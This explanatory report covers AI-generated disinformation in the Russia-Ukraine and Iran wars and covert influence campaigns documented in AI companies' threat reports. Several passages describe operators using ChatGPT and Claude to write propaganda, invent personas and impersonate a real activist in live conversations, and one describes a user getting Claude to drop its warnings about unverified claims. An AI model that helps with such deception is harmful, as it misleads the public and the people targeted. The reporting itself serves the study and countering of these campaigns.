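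The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) counted 35 videos that it suspected were altered with AI between 1 June and 30 August 2026 (eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August). Commercial detection software flagged at least ten of them as AI-altered with high confidence. The evidence for the others is mainly what analysts could see. ISW thinks the real number is higher because the software sometimes misses alterations that are obvious to a trained viewer.

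ISW dates the first such flag video it observed to 11 June, but similar forgeries seem to have appeared earlier. In the spring, Russia published a video that appeared to show Ukrainian paratroopers surrendering and raising a Russian flag in the village of Piskunivka. Kyiv Post's *Russia Floods Info Space With AI War Videos as Gains Stall* reported that Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, called the video an AI fabrication. On 27 August, General Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's General Staff, claimed that Russia had captured the same village, and the software flagged several scenes that supposedly showed Russian soldiers there.

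Because the scenery was real, analysts looked for mistakes in the soldiers and flags. In a video that the blogger Divgen posted on 27 July, a soldier outside the village of Bilyi Kolodiaz is impossibly tall and then vanishes. In another, from August, a flag melts into a roof. Forgers use quick cuts, zooms and pans to minimize the time such errors are on screen.

The Russian Defence Ministry circulated the best-known clip, which showed a Russian soldier waving a flag from a ruined building in Dobropillia, a town in the Donetsk region. Putin had announced the town's capture in October, but Ukrainian troops still held it nearly three weeks later. Ruslan Leviev, head of the open-source investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, noticed that the flag suddenly changes position, as if someone had reattached it to the pole by its opposite edge. He said neither video compression nor a faulty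 sensor could explain this. His analysis appears in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times investigation.

An army can also answer a claim of capture by filming in the place it holds. When Russian military channels announced the capture of Mohrytsia, in the Sumy region, Ukraine's 21st Mechanised Brigade released a video from one of its streets. *Могрица против AI-фейка*, published on the Russian-language site Командиры Провала ("Commanders of Failure"), cautions against treating a shot of a flag as proof that an army controls a village. The same caution applies to the brigade's video, which is good evidence against a complete Russian capture but does not show who held the other streets.

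### Who makes the flag videos?

The Institute for the Study of War attributes most of the false videos to a few pro-war bloggers and some military units, and found no sign that the practice is standard across the army. At least ten regiments and brigades feature in the videos. The blogger Voin DV credited one of them, the 36th Motorised Rifle Brigade, with taking seven settlements more than ten kilometres ahead of the Russian front line. A Ukrainian military observer had reported in March that the brigade's superiors had caught it exaggerating its gains, so the false reports probably predate the videos.

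The same ISW report also describes the footage as part of a "deliberate cognitive warfare campaign", which seems hard to reconcile with a grassroots effort. The two descriptions could both be right if units and bloggers make the videos and officials in Moscow decide which to use. The official Telegram channel of Russia's 3rd Combined Arms Army posted at least two suspected forgeries, and the Defence Ministry reposted several clips with obvious flaws. Those reposts do not prove that the ministry knew the clips were false, because someone in its press office may have believed them or not looked closely.

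People can make these videos without a state laboratory. According to the detection software, the videos came from Sora, made by the American company OpenAI, and Seedance, made by the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026 and reportedly planned to end developers' access on 24 September, but other generators remained available. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) describes a clip from 15 November that purportedly showed a Russian artillery strike in the town of Druzhkivka. ISW cited the clip as AI-doctored.

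### The dismissed commander

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the Russian command had dismissed a regiment commander for presenting AI-altered videos as proof of advances that had not happened. The sourcing is thin because all the articles depend on Rob Lee, a military analyst who reported the dismissal on 5 December. ISW repeated his report in its assessment that day, and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) and UNITED24 Media's *Russian Commander Reportedly Fired After AI-Faked Battlefield “Victories”* then drew on ISW's assessment. The commander remains unnamed, and ISW identified the regiment only as part of the Central Grouping of Forces, which is fighting around Dobropillia. UNITED24 Media adds that no Russian official had commented and that ISW could not verify the report.

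An earlier report makes the story more plausible. On 30 July, a Telegram channel that covers Russia's Northern Grouping of Forces claimed that the grouping's commander had dismissed the commander of the 127th Motorised Rifle Regiment and one of the regiment's battalion commanders over the video of the giant soldier at Bilyi Kolodiaz. This report also has a single source, and it concerns a different regiment in a different part of the front.

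About a week after the video appeared, the Russian Defence Ministry formally announced that its troops had "liberated" Bilyi Kolodiaz, while the Ukrainian General Staff placed them ten kilometres from the village. If the dismissals took place, the ministry announced the capture days after a senior general had punished officers for faking it, so either the correction never reached Moscow or the ministry ignored it.

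A false claim can do harm as it moves up the chain of command. Suppose a Russian colonel is ordered to take a village by Friday, fails, and sends his general an altered video of a flag there. The general's staff marks the village as Russian on its map, stops artillery fire on it, and orders another battalion through it towards a new objective. That battalion drives into Ukrainian positions that its headquarters believes are behind Russian lines.

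A source familiar with the Kremlin described this process to the Financial Times, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. An officer boasts to his colonel, the colonel to a general, and so on up to the General Staff and Putin, by which time the troops may already be retreating. Commanders then issue new orders as if the troops still held the ground. "Stalin shot people for doing this," the source added. *Venäjän joukoissa leviää tekoälyhuijaus, sotilaita lähetetään verilöylyyn* (Rydman, 2026) reports the same complaint from a Russian military blogger, who said that distorted reports give the command a false picture of the battlefield.

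A forged video meant for the public can also mislead headquarters. If the Defence Ministry reposts a unit's forgery, staff officers who have already received the unit's written report may take the video as independent confirmation. A colonel who forges a video to save his job cannot warn these officers that it is false, as the planners of an authorised deception could, because he is trying to deceive them.

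### How many videos are there?

Sensity AI identified more than 1,000 synthetic videos, the largest published figure, in what it calls a "narrative kill chain". According to Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare*, the videos aimed at Ukrainian soldiers portray resistance as futile and the front as collapsing, those aimed at civilians encourage exhaustion and acceptance of Russian terms, and those aimed at Western viewers attack Ukraine and its refugees.

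Sensity sells tools for detecting deepfakes, so it benefits when customers think the threat is large. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, which publicised the figure, is part of a government fighting the war. The figure could still be right, but no independent count covers the same material. ISW's 35 clips include only one kind of video over three months, so they can't be used to check it.

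Other counts measure different things. In mid-2024 the Ukrainian outlet Texty found a network of 2,000 fake TikTok accounts that campaigned against mobilisation. korabelov.info's *"Draft-dodgers" and "people-hunters"* describes a study whose researchers reported at least 159 channels and pages to social media companies. By then the companies had removed or blocked 29 pages and three posts, which had drawn more than 138 million views. But this material also included the work of bot farms and paid writers, and the study does not separate out the views of AI content. The evidence points to a campaign of at least dozens of videos, and probably many more, but does not support a reliable total.

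### Morale, bargaining or careers?

The surrender deepfakes and fake videos of sobbing conscripts are the clearest attempts to damage Ukrainian morale. The Center for Countering Disinformation sees a further aim of creating enough confusion for Russia to dismiss genuine evidence of its crimes as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Russia would benefit from this confusion whether or not anyone planned it.

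The flag videos are more useful for bargaining. Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026) reports that a new round of talks brokered by the Trump administration intensified the information war, as Moscow and Kyiv each tried to convince Washington that it was winning. Russia can more easily demand a town in negotiations if Ukraine is going to lose it anyway. On 3 July Putin held a staged meeting with commanders and greatly exaggerated Russian advances in Kostiantynivka. At least four suspected or confirmed forgeries from the town appeared that day and the next. According to a Russian presidential aide, Putin stressed the town's capture in a call with Trump on 4 July.

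The forgeries can also hide losses. On 12 August Zelensky reported that Ukrainian troops had retaken 26 settlements around Oleksandrivka. Two days later a Russian source posted footage that supposedly showed Russian soldiers still holding several of them. Detection software flagged scenes from six places.

Officers' career ambitions better explain many details of the clips. The clips often name the brigade or regiment that deserves the credit, which would matter far more to the general who set the unit's deadline than to an American negotiator. Many show villages that few people outside the region have heard of. The Institute for the Study of War also found that several of the units had been performing badly. The crude mistakes in the clips look more like the work of officers in a hurry than of a well-funded state programme. The timing of the Kostiantynivka videos fits both motives, since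 a unit eager to please Putin would also have had reason to post on the day of his meeting.

Officers and friendly bloggers probably make flag videos to protect reputations, and Moscow probably spreads some because they support its position in the talks. Dara Massicot of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in the Financial Times investigation, points out that the Kremlin faces no pressure at home to correct false claims. But exaggerated gains could harm Russia's bargaining. If Putin believes his army already holds towns such as Dobropillia, he may reject terms he would accept if he knew where his troops were.

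## How was AI-generated media used in the wars with Iran?

Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a larger war against Iran. In both wars, people saw AI-generated videos of missile strikes, wrecked cities and burning ships, and had little real footage to compare them with. Most of the fakes that fact-checkers examined exaggerated Iran's military success. The best-documented covert network, which was probably Israeli, urged Iranians to overthrow their government.

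### A newsreader on a hijacked stream

Iranian hackers had already used an AI-generated newsreader in December 2023, two months into Israel's war with Hamas. L'Orient Today reports that European channels on one brand of streaming box in the United Arab Emirates cut to the message "We have no choice but to hack to deliver this message to you". The newsreader then read a bulletin about the suffering of Palestinian women and children in Israeli prisons. Viewers in Britain and Canada reported similar interruptions.

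The hackers called themselves "For Humanity" and posted videos on Telegram of themselves breaking into three streaming services. Microsoft's *Iran surges cyber-enabled influence operations in support of Hamas* (2024) attributes the operation to Cotton Sandstorm, a hacking group of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), but only as an assessment. The FBI's *New Tradecraft of Iranian Cyber Group Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan aka Emennet Pasargad* (2024), a joint advisory with the US Treasury and Israel's cyber directorate, states outright that the group was responsible. The US and Israel are Iran's adversaries, but their finding agrees with Microsoft's.

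Microsoft's *Iran accelerates cyber ops against Israel from chaotic start* (2024) calls this the first Iranian influence operation it had detected in which AI played a key part. The break-in mattered more than the AI, which only replaced a human presenter. Red Sky Alliance, a threat intelligence company, writes that viewers believed they were watching legitimate news, but the hackers had just announced themselves on screen, hiding only that they worked for a government.

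In another Iranian operation that autumn, operatives posing as an Israeli activist group, "Tears of War", reportedly persuaded Israelis to hang banners in their neighbourhoods demanding Benjamin Netanyahu's removal as prime minister. The banners carried a picture of him that seems to be AI-generated. Microsoft describes the group behind the operation as a "likely" Iranian state actor.

### What did "the first AI war" count?

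Factnameh, a Canada-based organisation that checks claims about Iran, called the June 2025 war "the first AI war" in the title of an article published by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers. Writers often credit the phrase to EDMO as a finding. *The First AI War* describes individual fakes and gives no total.

A separate monthly brief, EDMO's *Israel-Iran War* (2025), reports that 31 fact-checking organisations published 1,502 articles in June 2025, of which 212 were about the war. Across all subjects, 147 articles (10 per cent) dealt with AI-generated content, a record. EDMO attributes the increase to the war but does not say how many articles were about both AI and the war.

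The brief doesn't show that generative AI produced more of the war's misinformation than traditional methods did, although Red Sky Alliance drew that conclusion from it. The 147 articles would make up 69 per cent of the 212 if they all concerned the war, but some were about other things, such as a fake picture of Greta Thunberg drinking a cocktail on a boat, so the true share could be above or below half. EDMO also counted articles rather than individual fakes, so a video that ten organisations checked counted ten times.

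*Ballistic Fakes*, a later study by the Israel Internet Association (ISOC-IL), analysed 592 fact-checks of the same war by 50 organisations in 15 languages. According to The Jerusalem Post, it found that 72 per cent of the false content mainly served Iran and 24 per cent could have served Israel. Of the AI-generated content, 90 per cent served Iran. These percentages describe who stood to benefit, which is easier to judge than who made the content. For example, an Iranian official, a sympathiser abroad and someone seeking views could all have posted the same video of Tel Aviv in ruins.

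Iranian state media spread such videos. The Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper linked to the state, posted one captioned "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". Factnameh traced it to an Arabic TikTok account that regularly publishes AI-generated scenes of destruction, so the newspaper had not made the video itself. State television showed a picture of a supposedly downed Israeli F-35 fighter, but the Star of David on the jet was misplaced and the grass beneath it was undamaged. Officials repeated the story for weeks. On 10 July state television withdrew it and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation".

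There were fakes favourable to Israel too, including an AI video of Iranians chanting "We love Israel".

### The bombing of Evin Prison

On 23 June 2025, the day before the ceasefire, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. In the Citizen Lab investigation *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues (2025) reconstructed what a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X did during the attack. They named the network PRISONBREAK.

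| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes begin |
| 11:52 | An account in the network reports an explosion at the prison |
| 12:05 | Another account posts an AI video of the prison entrance blowing up |
| 12:06 | Someone outside the network posts the earliest apparently genuine video the researchers found |
| 12:18 | The strikes end |
| 12:36 | The network starts telling people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates |

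Several international news outlets republished the AI video as genuine before BBC Persian identified it as fake. The video was easy to believe because Israel really was bombing the prison.

The network also assured people that the area was safe. Anyone who obeyed would have approached a prison complex minutes after an attack that, according to the Iranian authorities, killed 80 people. The appeal failed, and Iranian security forces took control of the site that afternoon. Most of the posts had almost no views, though one with a second video reached 46,000. X is blocked in Iran, so residents needed special software to see the posts.

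Evin was part of a longer campaign. On 15 June the accounts had told Iranians to withdraw their money and had posted video of queues at cash machines, in which one figure's body lost its shape, as often happens in AI video. From 20 June they urged people to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at eight each evening, a form of protest Iranians had used before. At least nine videos supposedly showed the chanting. Some were other people's recordings, cropped to hide their origin, and one looped a short clip with sound from another. The network also faked BBC Persian reports, much as Captain Hall had faked the Daily Mail in 1916. In August it shared a deepfake of three Iranian singers, all previously imprisoned for supporting protests, performing a well-known protest song with new words that called for revolution.

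Fittarelli and colleagues could not prove who ran the network, but they consider the Israeli government, or a contractor working for it, the most likely operator. They rate the likelihood that an American agency was responsible as "medium-high" and the likelihood that any other government was as low. These labels work better as a ranking than as probabilities, because two rival explanations cannot both be more likely than not, as "high" and "medium-high" might suggest.

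The timing is the best evidence, though it is weaker for the first video, which appeared 48 minutes after the first strike. A skilled team could have generated a few seconds of video in that time. A second, professionally edited video followed within an hour of the last strike, which is harder to explain without advance notice. The accounts also posted during Middle Eastern office hours, and about three-quarters of their posts came from the desktop version of X, although most people use X on a phone.

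Some of the other evidence hardly distinguishes between American and Israeli agencies, since both can find Persian speakers and people who know how to use AI. Israel's foreign minister reposted the video of the bombing, but journalists also shared it because they thought it was real. The case that Israel was responsible is good but circumstantial, and X does not give researchers the account records that might settle the question. IBTimes UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims* mentions a separate operation that the Israeli newspapers Haaretz and TheMarker exposed.

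### An aircraft carrier on fire

Soon after the 2026 war began, the IRGC claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln with ballistic missiles. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, replied that the missiles "didn't even come close". Lead Stories (2026), an American fact-checking site, reported that Central Command posted a photograph dated 28 February and a video dated 1 March, neither of which showed the damage seen in a viral clip. Central Command had an interest in denying a hit, but the clips offered as proof of one also had problems.

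Several videos circulated that falsely claimed to show the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln hit or on fire. NewsMeter's *Iran attacks US aircraft carrier?* found that an AI-generated video of a strike had been online since 27 August 2025, six months before the war. Particle.news' *U.S. Rejects Iranian Claim It Hit USS Abraham Lincoln* reports that AFP matched a clip of the burning carrier to an Instagram post from the same month, made with Google's video generator Veo 2. A third clip seems to have come from the video game Arma 3. *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire* (Duke, 2026) found that people had used it for a similar false claim in June 2025. A fourth was real footage of another American warship, the USS Bonhomme Richard, which burned in San Diego in 2020.

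AI-generated footage usually has no earlier original, but both AI clips had one because people had reused old clips. If a copy of a clip predates the claimed attack, the clip does not show that attack, whether it came from a camera, a game or an image generator.

It is less clear who chose the clips. The IRGC made its claim in its own name, but many of the videos spread through accounts with no proven connection to it. Thai PBS's *Claim of Iran sinking US aircraft carrier* blames Iran for using the Bonhomme Richard footage, but the Central Command statement it quotes denies the strike without saying where the video came from.

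### The radar in the wrong country

The Tehran Times also posted two satellite pictures that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) identified the site as a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain. The "before" picture was a Google Earth image from 10 February 2025. In the "after" picture, buildings had changed shape and the debris formed repeating patterns. Chopra's AFP report, *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (2026), noted that a row of parked cars stood in exactly the same places in both pictures, although more than a year had supposedly passed and the base had been under attack.

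The post had more than 950,000 views, and copies in several languages brought the total into the millions. The Tehran Times published the forgery, but nobody has publicly established who made it. The newspaper had taken its Tel Aviv video from another source in 2025, and someone may also have supplied this image already labeled with the wrong location.

Another fake image of the same radar was circulating. Thompson (2026), in *Fake Image Of Destroyed Early Warning AN/FPS-132 Radar In Qatar*, compared it with maps and an artist's old drawing of the site. The real radar, which warns of ballistic missiles, has three circular antenna faces on a large rectangular building, but the fake showed only one face, with eight sides.

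Iran had in fact hit the radar. Satellite images that appeared from 3 March showed damage to one face, according to The Aviationist (2026), and ABC News reported that a strike seemed to have damaged part of it. Militarnyi's *Iran Damages U.S. Strategic AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar* adds that Qatar's defence ministry confirmed that the radar was a target and that the other two faces might still work. The IRGC had announced on 28 February that the radar was "completely destroyed". Iran had also damaged the base in Bahrain that the forger used.

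The forgeries exaggerated successes that Iran could have shown with genuine pictures a few days later, and made those successes easier to doubt. PolitiFact quotes the researcher Mahsa Alimardani on the same problem with civilian deaths: Iranian media illustrated them with fabricated images, which others then used to deny the bombing. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot, 2026) discusses such denial after the strike on a school in Minab.

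### Why were genuine pictures scarce?

On the first day of the 2025 war, Factnameh expected the usual old photographs with false captions but found none. Residents of Tehran were posting so much real footage of the explosions that there was little need for substitutes. AI fakes appeared within a day, after Iran fired missiles at Israel. Israel had asked people not to share pictures of damaged areas, which could have helped Iran aim, and EDMO thinks the shortage of real pictures may have helped fake ones spread.

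Iran's government also shut down most internet access during the fighting. A shutdown stops the people nearest to an event from posting, while users abroad can continue. Suppose residents would have uploaded 90 genuine videos of an explosion and outsiders 10 fakes. If the shutdown blocks nine-tenths of the genuine videos, only 9 remain, and the share of fakes rises from 10 per cent to 53 per cent. The shutdown also prevents residents from correcting fakes, for example by reporting that a street shown in ruins is still standing.

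Satellite pictures could have filled part of the gap in 2026, but commercial providers restricted them to keep armies from using them to choose targets. Planet Labs, one of the largest providers, lengthened its delay for images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder. Old images remained available and were enough to expose the Tehran Times picture, but they could not show whether an Iranian missile had hit the radar that week.

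Forgers also imitated the independent analysts people consult at such times. An account on X used the name and logo of MizarVision, a Chinese satellite intelligence company that does not publish on X, to post pictures of burning oil installations in Qatar. The smoke plumes in one picture were nearly identical because someone had copied a single plume several times. Another AI-generated satellite image supposedly showed that American and Israeli jets had bombed an aircraft painted on the ground while Iran moved its real planes elsewhere. The image carried meaningless coordinates and SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add.

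### Governments, supporters and people paid by the view

The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the war in its first two weeks, as quoted by Currier (2026) in *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*. They included explosions that never happened and protests by soldiers who do not exist. Briefly's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* says they all promoted Iran's side. The Decoder more cautiously reports that most of them did, citing the analytics firm Cyabra.

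Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells disinformation detection, also estimated that Iranian-linked disinformation received more than 145 million views in under two weeks. The estimate depends on what the firm classes as Iranian-linked and is not limited to AI-generated content. It also counts views, not individual people, so someone who scrolls past ten posts is counted ten times.

Estimates of how common AI was depend on which claims were counted. The Quint's *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare* reports that by the 26th day of the war, nearly half of the claims the Indian outlet's fact-checkers had examined included AI visuals. EDMO's figure for June 2025 was 10 per cent, but it covered claims on every subject rather than one war, so the two figures cannot show how much the use of AI grew.

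Iran's government was responsible for some of the material. *In an asymmetrical war, Iran seeks an edge with its information war* (Myers, Hsu and Thompson) reports that researchers see a sophisticated Iranian campaign, with help from Russia and China, that mocks Donald Trump and invents attacks on American and Israeli targets. Attribution is firmest where a state outlet posted the content under its own name, and weaker for unnamed accounts that repeat Iran's claims, since sympathisers do this without instructions. The Decoder reports that an Iranian network of picture agencies passed AI-generated images to German publications, including Der Spiegel and Die Zeit, whose readers had no reason to suspect the images. This is the kind of laundering the KGB practised through newspapers, but it does not show that the Iranian state ordered the images.

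Some people who posted fakes may not have cared who won. X pays users according to how many people see their posts, and Brookings points out that this rewards sensational videos whether or not they are true. A person trying to earn money and an Iranian sympathiser may post identical clips. Outsiders usually cannot see who received a payment, so the share of fakes that came from each group is unknown.

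In *Disinformation and War Propaganda in the Iran-Israel-US War*, Saka (2026) includes the US government among the sources of manipulation, alongside Iran and Israel. The White House openly published edited war videos, some of which mixed footage of real strikes with clips from films and video games. These videos are white propaganda, meaning propaganda whose source is acknowledged, and not deepfakes. Few viewers would have mistaken a film scene for footage of Iran. The Arma 3 clip of the Lincoln also came from a game, but it was deceptive because people presented it as news. The White House videos could still mislead, because a montage of successful strikes leaves out missed targets and dead civilians.

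### What did the platforms change?

In the first weeks of the 2026 war, X changed its payment rules to penalize undisclosed AI-generated videos of the war. Creators who post them lose their share of revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again, according to Particle.news' *AI War Fakes Flood Social Platforms During Iran Conflict*. An AFP report carried by TPI Media Group found that AI videos of captured American soldiers and burning embassies continued to circulate on X despite the rule.

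The rule gives people who post for money a reason to stop, but only if X detects that a video is synthetic. It does not deter a government, which doesn't need the income. It also doesn't cover old or borrowed footage, so it would have applied to the two Lincoln clips made with AI, but not to the other two, which showed a video game and a burning ship in San Diego.

For most other corrections, X and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, rely increasingly on notes that users write and rate. Brookings warns that this system does not speed up in a crisis. A company can reassign its own moderators to cover a war within hours, but the algorithm that decides whether a user's note is helpful enough to display works the same way as in peacetime. The "Doomsday in Tel Aviv" video received a note in 2025, but the Tehran Times left the video online.

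## Who runs covert influence campaigns with AI, and how?

Most of the fakes about the wars with Iran were single pictures or videos that had to convince people for a day or two. A covert campaign that runs for months needs an organisation to study the audience, produce the content, invent people to present it, get it in front of readers and report the results to the sponsor. Investigators have found campaigns using AI for all five tasks, and much of their evidence comes from the companies that make the AI.

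### What an AI company can see

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta publish threat reports about misuse they have found on their own services. An AI company can read the prompts while operators are still preparing a campaign, but it can't see what happens to a text once someone has copied it elsewhere. Meta sees the fake accounts and their followers, but often can't tell what software wrote the posts. According to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), Meta now finds AI in virtually every influence network it disrupts, though this doesn't show how much the AI helps.

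In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI, which describes the case in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), learned this only from the editing request. The user also claimed that police teams had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download and run on their own computers, where no company can monitor their use.

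The threat reports therefore over-represent operators who use American services carelessly. Each company may also see only part of an operation. For example, a user who probably worked from Russia asked ChatGPT for prompts to enter into Google's Gemini, which presumably made the images. Companies partly make up for this by exchanging tips. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to that user, and one from OpenAI led Anthropic to a campaign in Kenya.

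The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that posted attacks on American data centres and OpenAI itself. OpenAI presents them as a threat to "democratic AI", but also reports that hardly anyone engaged with the posts.

### States, contractors and exiles

One Russian campaign was based in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. A Russian speaker there used Anthropic's model, Claude, to help run the daily output of Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner mercenary group created in 2017. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) connects the user to Politology, a Wagner influence branch that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in 2023. The user had Claude draft contracts that required staff to be loyal to the Central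 African president and to "Russia and its contingent". Claude also wrote the criteria for judging the staff's articles. The operators scored the articles themselves, then asked Claude whom to keep or fire.

Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, also looked for customers. One user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of Rybar's services, which included running social media accounts, placing paid articles in French-language media and operating an "investigative journalism" website about Africa. The most ambitious African project had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the sales pitches.

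Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for another Russian network, specialises in laundering stories to hide their origin. An invented whistleblower, played by an actor or generated with AI, makes an accusation on video. A fake or obscure news site reports it, and accounts with large followings then cite the site. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, counted 77 of the network's operations between August 2023 and March 2025. In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that investigators link to the network. According to the Treasury, Russian military intelligence had helped to pay for at least 100 websites and for a server that ran AI tools. Because the server was private, an AI company couldn't ban its users.

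The Chinese police user described a much larger workforce, with 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere. Many of their "cyber special operations" were meant more to silence particular critics than to persuade the public. Operators circulated a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. OpenAI could not check most of the user's claims, but Voice of America's Chinese service had reported this hoax in 2023.

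Chinese authorities also seem to buy such work from companies. OpenAI traced the data-centre posts to what was probably the social media team of a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. The best-known Chinese contractor is GoLaxy, whose internal documents leaked in 2025. According to the New York Times's account of them, which The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* summarises, GoLaxy scans social media and drafts replies that support Beijing's views. It has also run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and collected data on members of the US Congress. The company privately claims that it can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government, but its own claim is weak evidence that the product works.

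Taiwan is a regular target. One group of Chinese accounts that OpenAI banned in 2026 had asked for posts in the traditional characters used there. SC Media's *Meta takes down covert propaganda networks* describes a Chinese network that used AI-generated personas in Taiwan, Japan and Myanmar.

Anthropic linked three accounts to Iranian state propaganda institutions, including a "cognitive warfare" command room in a Mashhad seminary. The accounts' users had Claude write campaign plans, operating manuals and systems of personas. One planner wanted Iran's cultural attachés "not to be the narrator, but the director" of stories told by apparently independent voices.

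In 2026, Meta reported removing an Iran-linked network of 367 Facebook and 360 Instagram accounts that targeted Azerbaijan (Novruz, 2026). The Record describes an Iranian network of about 300 accounts and pages that Meta detected in late 2025. About 41,000 accounts followed its Instagram personas, but real users hardly interacted with them.

In August 2026 Meta announced that it had removed a smaller Iranian network of four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts aimed at Americans, according to JNS's *Meta removes 35 accounts of Iranian-linked network targeting US users*. The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities, and about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of their meme pages. They also wrote to politicians and news outlets to propose joint projects, but nobody accepted.

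Some firms run influence campaigns for any paying client. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake local news sites with differing politics. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to a platform with about a thousand fake X accounts, aimed mainly at Malaysian voters. AI also makes it possible for one person to run a campaign. Someone in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in turn to mass-produce false news supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Anthropic found no evidence that the party directed or funded the work.

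Governments friendly to the United States also run these campaigns. Anthropic attributes one operation "with high confidence" to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The user behind it managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote testimony on Sudan for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions not to mention the Emirates. One passage of Anthropic's report describes the testimony as delivered, but another says the company could not confirm that it was.

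### Where AI enters the work

Audience research used to require a staff of analysts. The Malaysian platform combined census data with millions of voter records to find divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. A campaign linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK scraped more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. An exile group can use such a list to tailor its messages, but the list would be just as useful to the Iranian police if they obtained it.

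In the content stage, LKM's sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Claude sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. The Bangladeshi operator's program requested content in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image prompts. Russian state media used Claude as a sub-editor. When Claude marked some claims as unverified, a user told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

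Yet the material meant to make a front organisation look respectable often comes from people rather than AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examines the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that ranks countries by "sovereignty" and flatters Russia. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled from its site, 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. One article, on migration, was credited to an Australian professor of food science. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write social media posts advertising the site.

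Another Russian front, the Social Research Center in Latin America, had real employees. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they did original research in good faith, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. An editor who checked the centre would have found that its researchers and their work were real.

Invented authors can get a story into a real newspaper. The byline of "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a Norwegian-trained political scientist, appeared on 53 articles, many of them on African news sites. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norwegian academic records, and his photograph matched that of a St Petersburg law student. An Iranian network used seven fake Western journalists to publish nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

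The operators of the MEK-linked campaign had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. This is harder to do by hand. When the Internet Research Agency posed as Americans a decade earlier, it needed an employee to write each reply.

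AI helps campaigns least with reaching people. A Rybar user once had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most successful got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that follower numbers probably mattered more than the use of AI. The comparison is better evidence that follower numbers mattered than that AI mattered less, because it included no human-written tweets.

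The Chinese police user reported that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them (less than 0.3 per cent) received more than 300 shares or comments. By contrast, Radio Lengo Songo broadcast its propaganda every day to an existing audience.

OpenAI and Anthropic rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6. The French agency's sites scored 2, the Burke Institute a low 3, and the radio station 4. OpenAI gave the operation behind the Social Research Center a 5, the highest rating it has given so far, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The scale measures how far a story travels, not how many people believe it. An operation that reaches the mainstream media gets a 4, even if few people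 read the article. The "Godsin" campaign scored a low 4, although its most popular Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers.

Independently of these ratings, NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI looked into the campaigns its users had boasted about. Those that placed stories in established media seemed to have reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

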